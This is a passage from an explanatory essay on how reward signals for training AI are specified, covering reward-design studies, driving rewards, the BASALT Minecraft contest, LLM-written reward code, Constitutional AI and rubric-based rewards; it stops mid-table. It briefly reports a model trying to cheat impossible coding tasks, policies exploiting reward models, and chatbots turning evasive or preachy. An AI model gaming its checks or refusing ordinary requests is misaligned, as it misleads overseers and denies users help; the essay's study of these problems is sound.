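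These scaling studies used a model in place of the human raters, so they measure how far training can push a policy before it departs from the judge's standard. They don't test whether that standard is right. A gold model based on the raters who rewarded copying in 2019 would have worked just as well in these studies, and a policy trained on those raters' answers could have reached the highest gold score on its curve and still copied.

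### Summarisers in 2025 and 2026

By 2022, developers had used the same method to train general assistants such as OpenAI's InstructGPT, for which summarising was one request among many. The Reddit posts are still in use, now mainly to test new training methods. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for example, trained a billion-parameter model to summarise them. The reward still came from a reward model, but a language model judged the resulting summaries against those from the standard method.

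AI judges now also do some of the raters' work in training. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to grade summaries of posts for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Stiennon and colleagues' instructions to raters used the same four headings, and some of the wording under them is identical. The raters in 2020 also had a training course, a chat room and video calls, while the model gets only the text and relies on its training for the rest.

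ROUGE is still in use. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) trained a small model to summarise several documents at once and compared three rewards: ROUGE, a reward model trained on human preferences between chatbot replies, and a new score for how well the summary's topics match those of the sources. One version combined the topic score with ROUGE.

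Some summaries no longer have a human reader. An AI agent working on a long task accumulates more history than it can process at once, so it needs a summary to continue from. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a summariser for this purpose by hiding blocks of the history and testing how well a model can reconstruct them using the summary. An AI judge checks how much of each block the reconstruction recovers and how much of the reconstruction is correct. The reward is the average of these two scores minus a penalty for length, since a summary that kept nearly everything would otherwise do best. Sparck Jones wanted to test summaries for librarians by whether the librarians bought the same books. *SUMONE* also tests summaries by how well they serve their purpose, and it can do so without people because the reader is a machine that uses the summary for one known purpose.

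## Can the reward be written by hand after all?

OpenAI's researchers found that ROUGE made a poor reward, but Lin designed it to score finished summaries, not to train models. A fairer test of whether people can write adequate rewards would look at people who tried to, but such evidence is scarce. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most researchers report results on established benchmarks, which come with a reward function, so many have never had to write their own.

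### Four numbers for a hungry agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people write a reward for a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. All of them had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research, and more than half were PhD students. The agent has 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it cannot eat while thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

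The reward has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct reward follows directly from the goal and is 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 whenever it is. Every available learning algorithm could learn from that reward. Even so, 16 of the 30 participants submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, so in some layouts an agent that maximised it perfectly would do the wrong thing. 25 of the rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, compared with 14 when they were in opposite corners.

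The main cause was that most participants graded each state by how good it seemed, whereas training adds up the rewards over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. An agent can collect 0.3 on every step by standing at the water and drinking. If the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller of the two grids, the agent loses about 12 points on the way back, because it is hungry and thirsty and gets −1 per step instead of 0.3. Each step of eating earns 0.7 more than a step of drinking, so the trip is worthwhile only if the agent eats for about 17 steps before it gets thirsty, and on average it gets thirsty after ten. The best policy under this reward is therefore to stay at the water and never eat.

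Nearly all the participants also shaped their rewards, adding hints about how to reach the goal, although the task did not require it. They tried about four rewards each and adjusted them according to how the agent did. This is normal practice; in a separate survey of 24 experts, 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

A designer who works by trial and error sees only how a reward performs with one learning algorithm and one group of settings. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor on later rewards from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of 0.07. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts,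 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. One person abandoned a reward that averaged 138,092 points on the true measure with a common algorithm and submitted one that averaged 1,031.

The study shows that trained people write bad rewards even for an easy task. But a one-line formula existed and the participants knew the goal, so the result is not evidence that the task was hard to formalise. The participants went wrong by trying to help the agent along, which better teaching might correct. Booth and colleagues also acknowledge that their method needs a known measure of success, so they could not have used it on a task without one.

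Later work has tried to help reward designers. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) asked practitioners to choose between rewards on behalf of someone else, and tested whether it helped to show them how well each reward agreed with that person's preferences. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) applied the idea to Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. An expert compared 148 pairs of clips, and 11 participants tuned the weights of a reward. Ten of them still chose a reward that gives points along the way instead of only for a landing. In both studies the designer writes the formula, but human comparisons are used to judge it.

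### Rewards for self-driving cars

Driving is a harder case because there is no agreed measure of a good journey. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, most from leading conferences and journals. For nine of the papers, they could estimate the total reward for a journey. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half the journey and then crashes. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher total.

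They then asked how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would earn a higher reward. Suppose a reward gives 100 points for completing a ten-kilometre journey, −50 for a journey that ends in a crash halfway, and 0 for staying parked. A car that crashes on two journeys out of three averages 0 points, the same as a parked car, and drives 20 kilometres for every two crashes. So driving scores higher than staying parked for any car that averages more than ten kilometres between crashes. To raise this threshold to a million kilometres, the designer would have to score a crash at about minus ten million points.

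Even the strictest of the nine published rewards scored driving above not driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would. The rewards came from research prototypes, and one was for a racing game, where crashes matter less. The calculations also leave out the discounting that nearly every team used in training. But the rewards were so far off that these qualifications make little difference.

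The designers had a reason to keep the penalty low. At the start of training a car crashes constantly, and with a realistic penalty it may learn to stand still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves. Without such measures, the agent may be unable to learn from a reward that correctly reflects what people want.

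In 13 of the 19 papers, part of the reward depended on how the car drove rather than on the results. One paper's reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward described trial and error.

These failures come closer to supporting the third premise than the Hungry Thirsty failures do. A complete reward would have to measure and weigh progress, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the car, passenger comfort and the effects on everyone nearby. The right weights would differ between regions and between the people affected. Knox and colleagues explore using money as a common unit. They do not say the problem is impossible to solve, but they do not claim to have solved it.

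Anyone can see that a parked car is better than a crashed one. The check that exposed flaws in seven of the nine rewards was a comparison between two attempts, which is the kind of judgement reward models learn from.

Checking a reward thoroughly is much harder. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from Knox and colleagues' list of eight checks. One of those checks is whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour, which the review considered impractical to test by hand for anything as complex as driving. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) had proposed software that picks new situations for testing a reward. The researchers tried it with 14 robotics experts, who revised simplified driving rewards over four rounds. There was no true reward to compare the results with, so the researchers counted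 violations such as collisions and leaving the track.

### A bet on four Minecraft tasks

The 2021 argument for human feedback came with a contest that put the premise at risk. It was called BASALT, for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, and it ran in 2021 and again in 2022. The organisers described four tasks in plain English:

| Task | What the agent had to do | Time limit in 2022 |
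|---|---|---|
| Cave | Find a cave without digging down to one, and stop inside it | 3 minutes |
| Waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then stop where the view of it makes a scenic picture | 5 minutes |
| Animal pen | Build a pen beside a village house and get at least two animals of one kind into it, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
| House | Build a house in the style of the village, without harming the village, and give a brief tour | 12 minutes |

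The organisers provided recordings of people doing each task but no reward function. Teams could use any method, including a reward they wrote themselves. Judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and said which had done better. A rating system called TrueSkill turned these judgements into scores, which the organisers adjusted so that the average score of the agents compared was zero.

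In an online discussion in 2021, Shah defended the decision to allow any method. He argued that if rewards really are hard to specify, there should be tasks on which people fail even when they are free to try. Designers of real systems know what the task is, so a ban would have excluded methods they could use. The organisers did forbid teams to extract data from inside the game, because nobody can read the state of the physical world that way. A hand-written reward therefore had to work from the pixels on the screen.

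He was less confident about heuristics, meaning scripts that control the agent directly. The organisers had already dropped a couple of candidate tasks that looked too easy to solve by hand. For the remaining four, Shah predicted that scripts would fall short unless someone put so much work into them that learning from demonstrations would have been quicker. A critic replied that he could imagine making the waterfall without machine learning, given a massive effort. Even if scripts succeeded on such simple tasks, he thought, they might still fail at harder ones, such as following any instruction in ordinary language.

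### What won

In 2021, about 300 people registered and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. According to Shah and colleagues' retrospective, the winning team, KAIROS, divided each task into stages and wrote a program to switch between them. The program recognised what was on the screen using a classifier trained on about 82,000 images that people had labelled as showing caves, water, animals and so on. The agent learned to walk around by imitating the recordings, and the team scripted most of the rest. In the cave task, for example, a script ended the attempt as soon as the classifier indicated with high confidence that the agent was in a cave.

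KAIROS won with an average of 0.67, entirely because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task. On caves it scored −0.23, about the same as the organisers' simple imitation baseline. The team obsidian came second with 0.61 by imitating the recordings, using the same method for every task. The difference was so small that the organisers thought a second round of judging might have changed the order.

The third team, NotYourRL, averaged 0.55. It had planned to follow Ibarz and colleagues' method of combining demonstrations and comparisons, but ran out of time to collect comparisons from people. Instead, it generated them with a rule that always ranked clips of a human player above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model learned to predict these rankings with more than 80 per cent accuracy on all four tasks, but training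 on it did not visibly improve the agent. The team submitted the version that had learned only by imitation.

No person had expressed the preferences behind this result, so it doesn't show that learning from human preferences fails. The rule was a proxy that the team had written by hand and then passed through a neural network. The reward model could score well by recognizing how human players move the camera, for example, without learning anything about waterfalls. Among the top three entries, this reward was the closest to a hand-written one, and it did not help.

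Everyone in the 2022 contest had a better start because OpenAI supplied VPT, a large model that had learned to play Minecraft from videos, so agents could already find their way around. The table shows some of the scores reported in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), along with those of two expert human players and an agent that pressed keys at random.

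| Entry | Method | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp | Scripts, image recognition and imitation | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying actions from similar moments in the recordings | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Baseline | Imitation | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
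| KAIROS | Imitation and human comparisons | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation and human comparisons | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random | | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp's programmers noticed that in every task the agent had to walk around, find the right place and then do the job. They used VPT for the walking and trained image recognisers on about 26,000 labelled pictures to find caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. They scripted much of the rest. To build a house, the agent ran fixed sequences of key presses for the pillars, walls and door.

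KAIROS, which won in 2021 with scripts, returned with mostly the same members and a method much closer to what the organisers had hoped for. Its agent imitated the recordings, while a reward model learned from people's comparisons of videos of the agent. The team came ninth, slightly below the imitation baseline, and received a research prize.

### Two readings of the leaderboard

Shah's bet about heuristics turned out badly. A partly scripted agent won both contests, the second by a wide margin, while the two entries designed around human comparisons did no better than plain imitation. A team that only wanted a working agent in 2022 would have been right to use scripts.

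But even with scripts, GoUp and KAIROS needed a great deal of human feedback, which for Shah and colleagues includes any information about what the designer wants. People labelled thousands of pictures of caves, and a network learned from them what a cave looks like from the inside, without anyone writing a formula for it. The scripts handled the steps that programmers could specify exactly, such as placing the blocks of a wall.

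Neither winner wrote a reward function. Their scripts specified the behaviour itself, so their victories provide little evidence about whether people could have written a reward for the same tasks. The scripts also did not solve the tasks. In 2022 even the weaker human player outscored GoUp by 1.44 points on average. The scores depend on who else is in the contest, so they do not measure how much of a task an agent completed, but the judges clearly preferred the human players on every task.

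The contest was also a poor test of learning from comparisons. For the final check, the organisers retrained each leading entry for at most four days on one graphics card of a type from 2014, with at most ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks. In the judging, people took more than five minutes per comparison (273 hours for 3,049), although this included answering further questions and explaining their choice. At that pace, ten hours yields about 28 comparisons per task. Even at the 750 an hour that Ibarz and colleagues estimated for very short Atari clips, it would yield fewer than 1,900 per task. About 1,000 had been enough to improve on imitation in most of the Atari games, but a clip of under two seconds shows very little of someone building a house. KABasalt, the other team that used comparisons, also had to spend much of its effort getting incompatible software to work together.

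The judges often could not tell which entry was better. In 2021, they called 80 per cent of comparisons a draw. In 2022, the share fell to 28 per cent for caves and 31 per cent for waterfalls, but it was still 44 per cent for pens and houses. The organisers had also replaced a small group of contractors with online workers as judges, so better agents may not be the only reason for the fall. A judge who sees two agents wander around a village and build nothing has no reason to prefer either, and a reward model would learn little from that comparison.

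### Scoring the waterfall by rule

The organisers later published the recordings and judgements as a dataset, which Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) describe in *BEDD*. The dataset contains nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the four tasks, and for each of the 3,049 comparisons it records several answers besides the overall winner. In the waterfall task, for instance, judges said which agent had chosen the better location and which had taken the better picture.

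These extra answers show what a simple check would miss. GoUp's agent made waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players' rate, but did poorly on every other question, including those about the location and the picture. The dataset also includes rough measures of progress that a computer can count, such as how often a player clicks the right mouse button, which mostly means placing a block. Milani and colleagues recommend watching these measures during training but warn against using them as a target, because an agent could easily exploit them.

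The best results on two of the tasks now come from Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), who introduced a system called Mirror in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*. Mirror has two parts. A video model, trained on about 2,900 hours of human play and then on the contest's recordings, generates a short video of what a good player would do next. Another model guesses which keys and mouse movements would make that happen. The agent tries them, sees what actually happens and learns from the result, whether or not it matched the plan. It needs no reward function and no record of which keys the human players pressed. Five hours of play in the game were enough to produce these success rates:

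| Task | Mirror | Mirror trained on recorded key presses | GoUp | UniTeam | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82% | 91% | 36% | 64% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 45% | 36% | 0% | 100% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 91% | 0% | 100% |

The test used only eleven Minecraft worlds, so 36 per cent means four successes. Still, demonstrations clearly beat scripts on caves. UniTeam, which copied from the recordings, had already beaten GoUp on that task in 2022. On waterfalls, the version without recorded key presses only tied with GoUp. Four years after the contest, scripts were still ahead on pens and houses, where no learned agent in the comparison succeeded even once.

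To get these percentages, Ryu and colleagues replaced the judges with rules. An agent succeeds at the cave task if it enters a cave or a ravine. It succeeds at the waterfall task if it empties the bucket and finishes with the waterfall in view. The paper presents the waterfall task as fuzzy because the result has to be beautiful and the picture aesthetic, but the rules measure neither quality. An agent that emptied its bucket over a low ledge and faced the water from one step away would pass.

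The house results suggest how much difference in quality a pass mark can hide. GoUp's success rate of 91 per cent is close to the 100 per cent that people achieved. In 2022, however, judges gave GoUp's houses a score of 1.11 and the human players' houses about 2.3.

Rules are still useful for testing because they require few resources, anyone can apply them in the same way, and they allow comparisons between systems from different years, which the contest's relative scores do not. Mirror never trained on these rules, so it could not have learned to exploit them. The waterfall rule would be much riskier as a reward, because training would favour whichever way of emptying the bucket and looking at it was quickest to learn.

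The same paper includes a clearly defined task, in which an agent must progress from chopping wood to mining a diamond. Researchers have written rewards for this task. Dreamer V3, an agent trained on such a reward, crafted an iron pickaxe in 1.7 per cent of its attempts after about ten million steps of play. Under the same time limit and after about as much play, Mirror did so in 8.6 per cent without any reward. Mirror had the advantage of thousands of hours of human video and a hand-written program that selected which item to pursue next. Still, the comparison suggests that demonstrations can be useful even when a reward can be written by hand.

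### Reward code from language models

The best evidence against the third premise comes from language models that write reward functions as program code. In 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues published a system called Eureka, which works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the code that defines the simulated world, and writes 16 different reward functions.
2. The system trains an agent on each one and measures how well the agent does the task.
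3. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, along with a record of how each part of it behaved during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The system repeats the last two steps several times. Across 29 simulated environments, most of them involving robots that walk or handle objects, Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of the tasks. Combined with a series of gradually harder exercises, the rewards were also used to train a simulated robot hand to spin a pen.

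Text2Reward, which Tianbao Xie and colleagues also published in 2023, did similar work for robot arms. On 13 of 17 tasks, the rewards its language model wrote worked as well as or better than rewards written by experts. Its rewards also taught simulated robots six new movements with success rates above 94 per cent. One was Hopper's backflip, which Christiano and colleagues had taught with 900 human comparisons.

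So the third premise has already stopped being true of some tasks, and language models have become much better programmers since then. But in nearly all of these tasks, the code can read exact quantities from the simulator, such as the height of the robot's body or the distance between its hand and a drawer. In Eureka's experiments, a program could also already measure success, so the model had to find a reward that would help the agent succeed. That problem defeated the participants in Hungry Thirsty, and Eureka shows that a machine can often solve it better than people do. However, Eureka's search is itself a form of trial and error, and a reward it selects may also suit only the algorithm used in the search.

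The waterfall task has neither feature. An agent in the contest saw only the screen, and no program could determine which of Eureka's 16 candidates had produced the most beautiful result. Better programming would not solve this, because the search needs a way to tell good results from bad ones.

Where no such measure exists, these systems rely on human feedback. Text2Reward lets a user watch the trained robot and say in ordinary words what it is doing wrong, and the language model then revises the reward code. Ma and colleagues tried something similar using Eureka with a running humanoid. Eureka's earlier reward favored speed, and a person's comments led it to write one that favored a steadier gait. The new gait was slower, but 15 of 20 people preferred it.

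Later systems have taken both routes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites RF-Agent, which organises the search for reward code as a tree, and REvolve, a 2025 system that builds human feedback into the search. REvolve's tasks include driving, for which Knox and colleagues found that experts had written rewards that favoured a crash over staying parked. In REvolve, a language model proposes reward functions, the system trains an agent on each, and people compare videos of the results. Their preferences decide which functions are kept for the next round.

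REvolve produces a formal specification, although people's judgements determine which one. Unlike a reward model, this specification is a program that an engineer can read before any car uses it, for example to check how many points it deducts for a collision.

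## Instructions, rubrics and AI judges

Shah and colleagues wanted an AI assistant to check with Alice about her necklace whenever a human assistant would. In 2021, developers mostly had to teach such a standard by example, because few programs could use it as a written sentence. Today a language model can read that sentence and a transcript of Alice's conversation and judge whether the assistant should have asked, and engineers can train on its answer. Designers can therefore state what they want in ordinary words instead of a formula or a set of examples, and an AI judge can apply those words to as many outputs as training produces.

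### Principles instead of harm labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot this way at Anthropic. Their earlier chatbots had learned from human comparisons and often dodged sensitive questions, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. They wanted the new one to decline harmful requests and explain why. For this they collected no human labels of harm. They wrote two sets of 16 principles, one for criticising answers and one for comparing them. One principle for comparisons asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Training went as follows:

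1. A model that had learned from people to be helpful, but not to avoid harm, answers a prompt meant to provoke it, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The model criticises its own answer under a principle drawn at random, then rewrites the answer. It does this four times for each prompt.
3. Engineers train a new model to imitate the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes two answers to each prompt. A language model reads both, along with one of the principles, and gives the probability that each is the better one.
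5. A reward model learns from 182,831 of these AI judgements and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds much as it did for Stiennon and colleagues' summariser.

Crowdworkers who talked to the chatbots found the new one less harmful, at any given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human harm labels. The test somewhat favoured the new chatbot, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion, while the harm labels had been collected without that instruction. Principles are also easier to correct than labels, since Anthropic would have had to collect the labels again but could rewrite a principle in a minute. With too much training, the new chatbot became preachy and told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, and its behaviour seemed to improve.

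The principle about a wise and friendly person is 23 words long, including its opening question, so sixteen principles of that length would come to fewer than 400 words. Because raters made mistakes, each of Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 comparisons could carry only about 0.36 bit, or roughly 3 kilobytes in total, the size of 500 words of plain text. The principles and the comparisons therefore contain similar amounts of information, but the principles took far less work. Neither could teach a model what wisdom or politeness is. The principle refers to a kind of person already described in the judge's training text. When Bai and colleagues used more principles for rewriting, a reward model scored the rewritten answers as no less harmful than before, which is what one would expect if the principles mainly called up a standard the model already had.

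### Behaviour documents

Developers have since moved from short lists to long documents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is free for anyone to reuse. It is 84 pages long and names the model Claude itself as its main reader, according to *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues). *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the constitution as a move away from a simple list. *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the constitution explains the reason for each principle to help Claude deal with new situations. A few rules remain absolute, such as the ban on helping with biological weapons mentioned in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

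Giving an assistant the reason for a rule may help where the rule breaks down. The rule about Alice's rent fails if she owns her home, but an assistant that knew the reason for it, that she may have forgotten a bill, could work out that it doesn't apply to her.

The constitution reaches the model through training data, which according to InfoQ includes example conversations and rankings of responses. These are the same kinds of data that were produced from the principles in 2022. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar role and sets out a chain of command for when aims conflict. OpenAI trains its models to follow it but acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully do so. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the document a target to train towards and evaluate against. Both companies have written down much of what they want, but to train on it they still need a way to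 score what a model does.

### Tasks with and without an automatic check

Scoring is easiest when a program can do it. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and for code, it runs unit tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Computing this verifiable reward takes few resources per answer, and a model cannot earn it by sounding confident. Models can still cheat, as Claude Opus 4.7 tried to do in the impossible coding tasks that Bowkis and colleagues cite.

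Much of what people want from language models has no automatic check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4 per cent of use is open-ended, which covers creative writing, advice and brainstorming. Other tasks can be checked only in part. When a model answers a question about a picture, a program may be able to check the final answer but not whether the model described the picture correctly or reasoned soundly.

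In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each mixed task into separate criteria. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time of day, a language model copies the value out of the response and a program compares it with the correct one. An AI judge marks the criteria that no program can check. The researchers trained a model on three collections of questions about images. Its average score on 15 tests was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher with the mixed reward than with verifiable rewards alone.

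### From a list of criteria to a reward

A list of criteria like this is called a rubric, a term from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that a grader can check one at a time. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used rubrics to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions in medicine and science.

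In most of the experiments, a stronger language model, OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o, wrote the rubrics. For each question, it read a reference answer and produced 7 to 20 weighted criteria. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but a careful doctor would begin with about 150. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to the formula, 5 to the dose of 150, and 4 to an explanation of why the first dose should be partial.

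During training, an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, reads the question and a response and decides whether the response meets each criterion. If cⱼ is 1 for a criterion the response meets and 0 for one it misses, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight, then

reward = Σ wⱼ cⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

Suppose the rubric for summarising the article about the heart medicine has three criteria: report the two deaths (weight 5), mention the kidney disease (3) and stay under 50 words (1). A short summary that reports the deaths but leaves out the kidney disease earns 5 + 1 = 6 of the 9 available points, so its reward is 6/9, or about 0.67. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program checks.

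The policy then has to learn from the reward. Gunjal and colleagues used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same question and training compares them with one another. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With four summaries, the calculation looks like this:

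| Summary | Deaths (5) | Kidney disease (3) | Under 50 words (1) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 9/9 | 1.37 |
| B | yes | no | yes | 6/9 | 0.34 |
| C | no | yes | yes | 4/9 | −0.34 |
| D | no | no | yes | 1/9 | −1.37 |

Training makes every token of A and B more likely and every token of C and D less likely, in proportion to the advantage. If the other three summaries had all earned 9/9, B's same reward of 6/9 would have been the lowest in the group, and training would have made B less likely.

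Summary C earns nearly half the points without mentioning that anyone died. A weighted sum allows this because minor virtues can make up for a serious omission. Yu and colleagues therefore set the whole reward to zero when a response clearly fails an essential criterion. Gunjal and colleagues instead showed the judge the full list of criteria and asked for a single mark from 1 to 10 for the whole response. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, but it is less transparent because nobody can see how the judge combined the criteria.

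### What training on rubrics has achieved

Later work varied who writes the criteria and when. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the judge write new criteria for each pair of responses it compares. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from experts' comments on about a hundred examples. Motwani and colleagues introduce one criterion at a time during training.

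| Work | Task and measure | Baseline | Baseline result | Result with rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Answering health questions, score on HealthBench | AI judge gives 1 to 10 without criteria | 23.9% | 35.9% |
| Jia and colleagues | Picking the better of two responses, average of four benchmarks | Best open scalar reward model | 84.3 | 89.4 |
| Bansal and colleagues | Rewriting search queries, answer found in the top three passages | Reward of 1 or 0 for finding the answer | 68.0% | 74.0% |
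| Motwani and colleagues | Writing short stories, share of comparisons won against the untrained model | Fixed rubric | 57.5% | 73.9% |

HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote the marking criteria. A model trained on rubrics might do well there partly because the test also uses rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues' models also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with no rubric, but the relative gain over training with a judge given no criteria was only 7 per cent, compared with up to 31 per cent on HealthBench in the same experiments.

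Jia and colleagues' five-point lead needs a similar qualification, because their judge had 235 billion parameters while the best scalar reward model, which gives each response a single number, had only 8 billion. When they used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 for both methods, rubrics still scored higher, at 82.6 against 77.6, so the criteria do help, but the smaller judge did not match the larger one's 84.3. When they used the system as a reward for training, the average over five benchmarks was 71.3, compared with 68.4 for a scalar reward model. Almost three quarters of that gain came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2.

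Bansal and colleagues work at Vanguard, an investment company, where staff search large collections of documents. They explain why a reward of 1 or 0 can leave GRPO with little to learn from. If every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero. With a chance p of success and G responses, this happens with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

For a hard question with p = 0.1 and a group of eight, the result is 0.43, so training wastes 43 per cent of such groups. The researchers measured this on their own task and found that only 6.5 per cent of groups contained any difference in reward. With the experts' rubric in the reward, 44.6 per cent did.

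Finer rewards were not enough by themselves, however. A reward that graded how well the search went, without the rubric, produced differences in 41.4 per cent of groups. Yet the answer appeared in the top three passages 71.9 per cent of the time, the same as when searching with the user's original question. Only the rubric did better, at 74.0 per cent. The rewriter trained on the reward of 1 or 0 did worse than no rewriter, so the six points in the table overstate the rubric's benefit. The experiments also used general-knowledge questions with known answers, not financial documents.

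Motwani and colleagues' method relies on the idea that recognising a good story is easier than writing one. The judge is a frozen copy of the model they train, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It compares stories two at a time under a single criterion, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 steps the method adds a new criterion, which gets half the weight, while the older ones share the other half. With three criteria, the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's to the original's 70.5 per cent of the time. AI judges agreed that the stories had improved, but not on how much. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the trained model's stories in 59.2 per cent of comparisons, yet when it scored stories separately against a rubric, it gave them 40.0 out of 100 and the original model's 40.8.

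### What a written comment adds

Two of these methods depend on people explaining their judgements. A good-or-bad verdict on a summary carries at most one bit. Suppose the summary has five sentences and a reader looks for four kinds of error. A comment such as "The third sentence gets the number of deaths wrong" picks out one of twenty combinations of sentence and error, which is about 4.3 bits if all are equally likely. A comment can also apply to other texts, as "Doctors need to know about existing illnesses" applies to every summary of a medical trial.

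GRPO cannot train on a sentence, so someone has to convert the comment into an example or a score. Bai and colleagues converted comments into examples by having the model rewrite its answer after each criticism. The model wrote the criticisms itself, so the researchers could easily test what they added by leaving them out and asking for a rewrite straight away. Without the criticisms, small models gave more harmful answers, by a reward model's score, but large models' answers hardly changed, so a capable model apparently gained little from a comment it could have worked out for itself. Many of the criticisms were inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten answers were usually still better than the originals.

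An expert's comment may contain something the model could not have worked out. Bansal and colleagues asked experts to grade about a hundred rewritten queries and explain each grade. The explanations kept returning to four points, and these became the criteria:

- whether the new query asked for the same information (weight 0.35)
- whether it kept the important names, numbers and dates (0.25)
- whether it was more specific (0.25)
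- whether it was well formed (0.15)

The researchers checked the rubric against expert grades they had held back, then let an AI judge apply it throughout training. The training set had 79,000 questions with eight rewrites each, so a hundred explained grades led to more than 600,000 scores.

A hundred grades with explanations is very little human feedback by earlier standards. Gao and colleagues' reward models did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The tasks are too different to say that one explanation is worth twenty comparisons, and Bansal and colleagues did not train a system on the hundred grades without the explanations. They found a two-point gain from adding the rubric, and some of that gain must come from what the judge had already learned about search queries.

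Jia and colleagues applied comments more broadly, using them to revise the written guideline their AI judge follows when choosing criteria. People read cases in which the judge had disagreed with human choices, and approved changes to the guideline only if they would apply to many cases. On a benchmark of Chinese users' preferences, this raised the judge's agreement with people from 80.9 to 82.3 per cent. The changes took effect immediately because the judge only needed the new text. Text2Reward had already used comments in a similar way to revise reward code.

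### Whether written criteria can replace human judgements

If written principles can replace tens of thousands of harm labels, perhaps people could write down what they want and no longer have to judge outputs. The methods described so far differ in how close they come to this.

| Method | What people wrote | Human judgements or answers behind the training signal |
|---|---|---|
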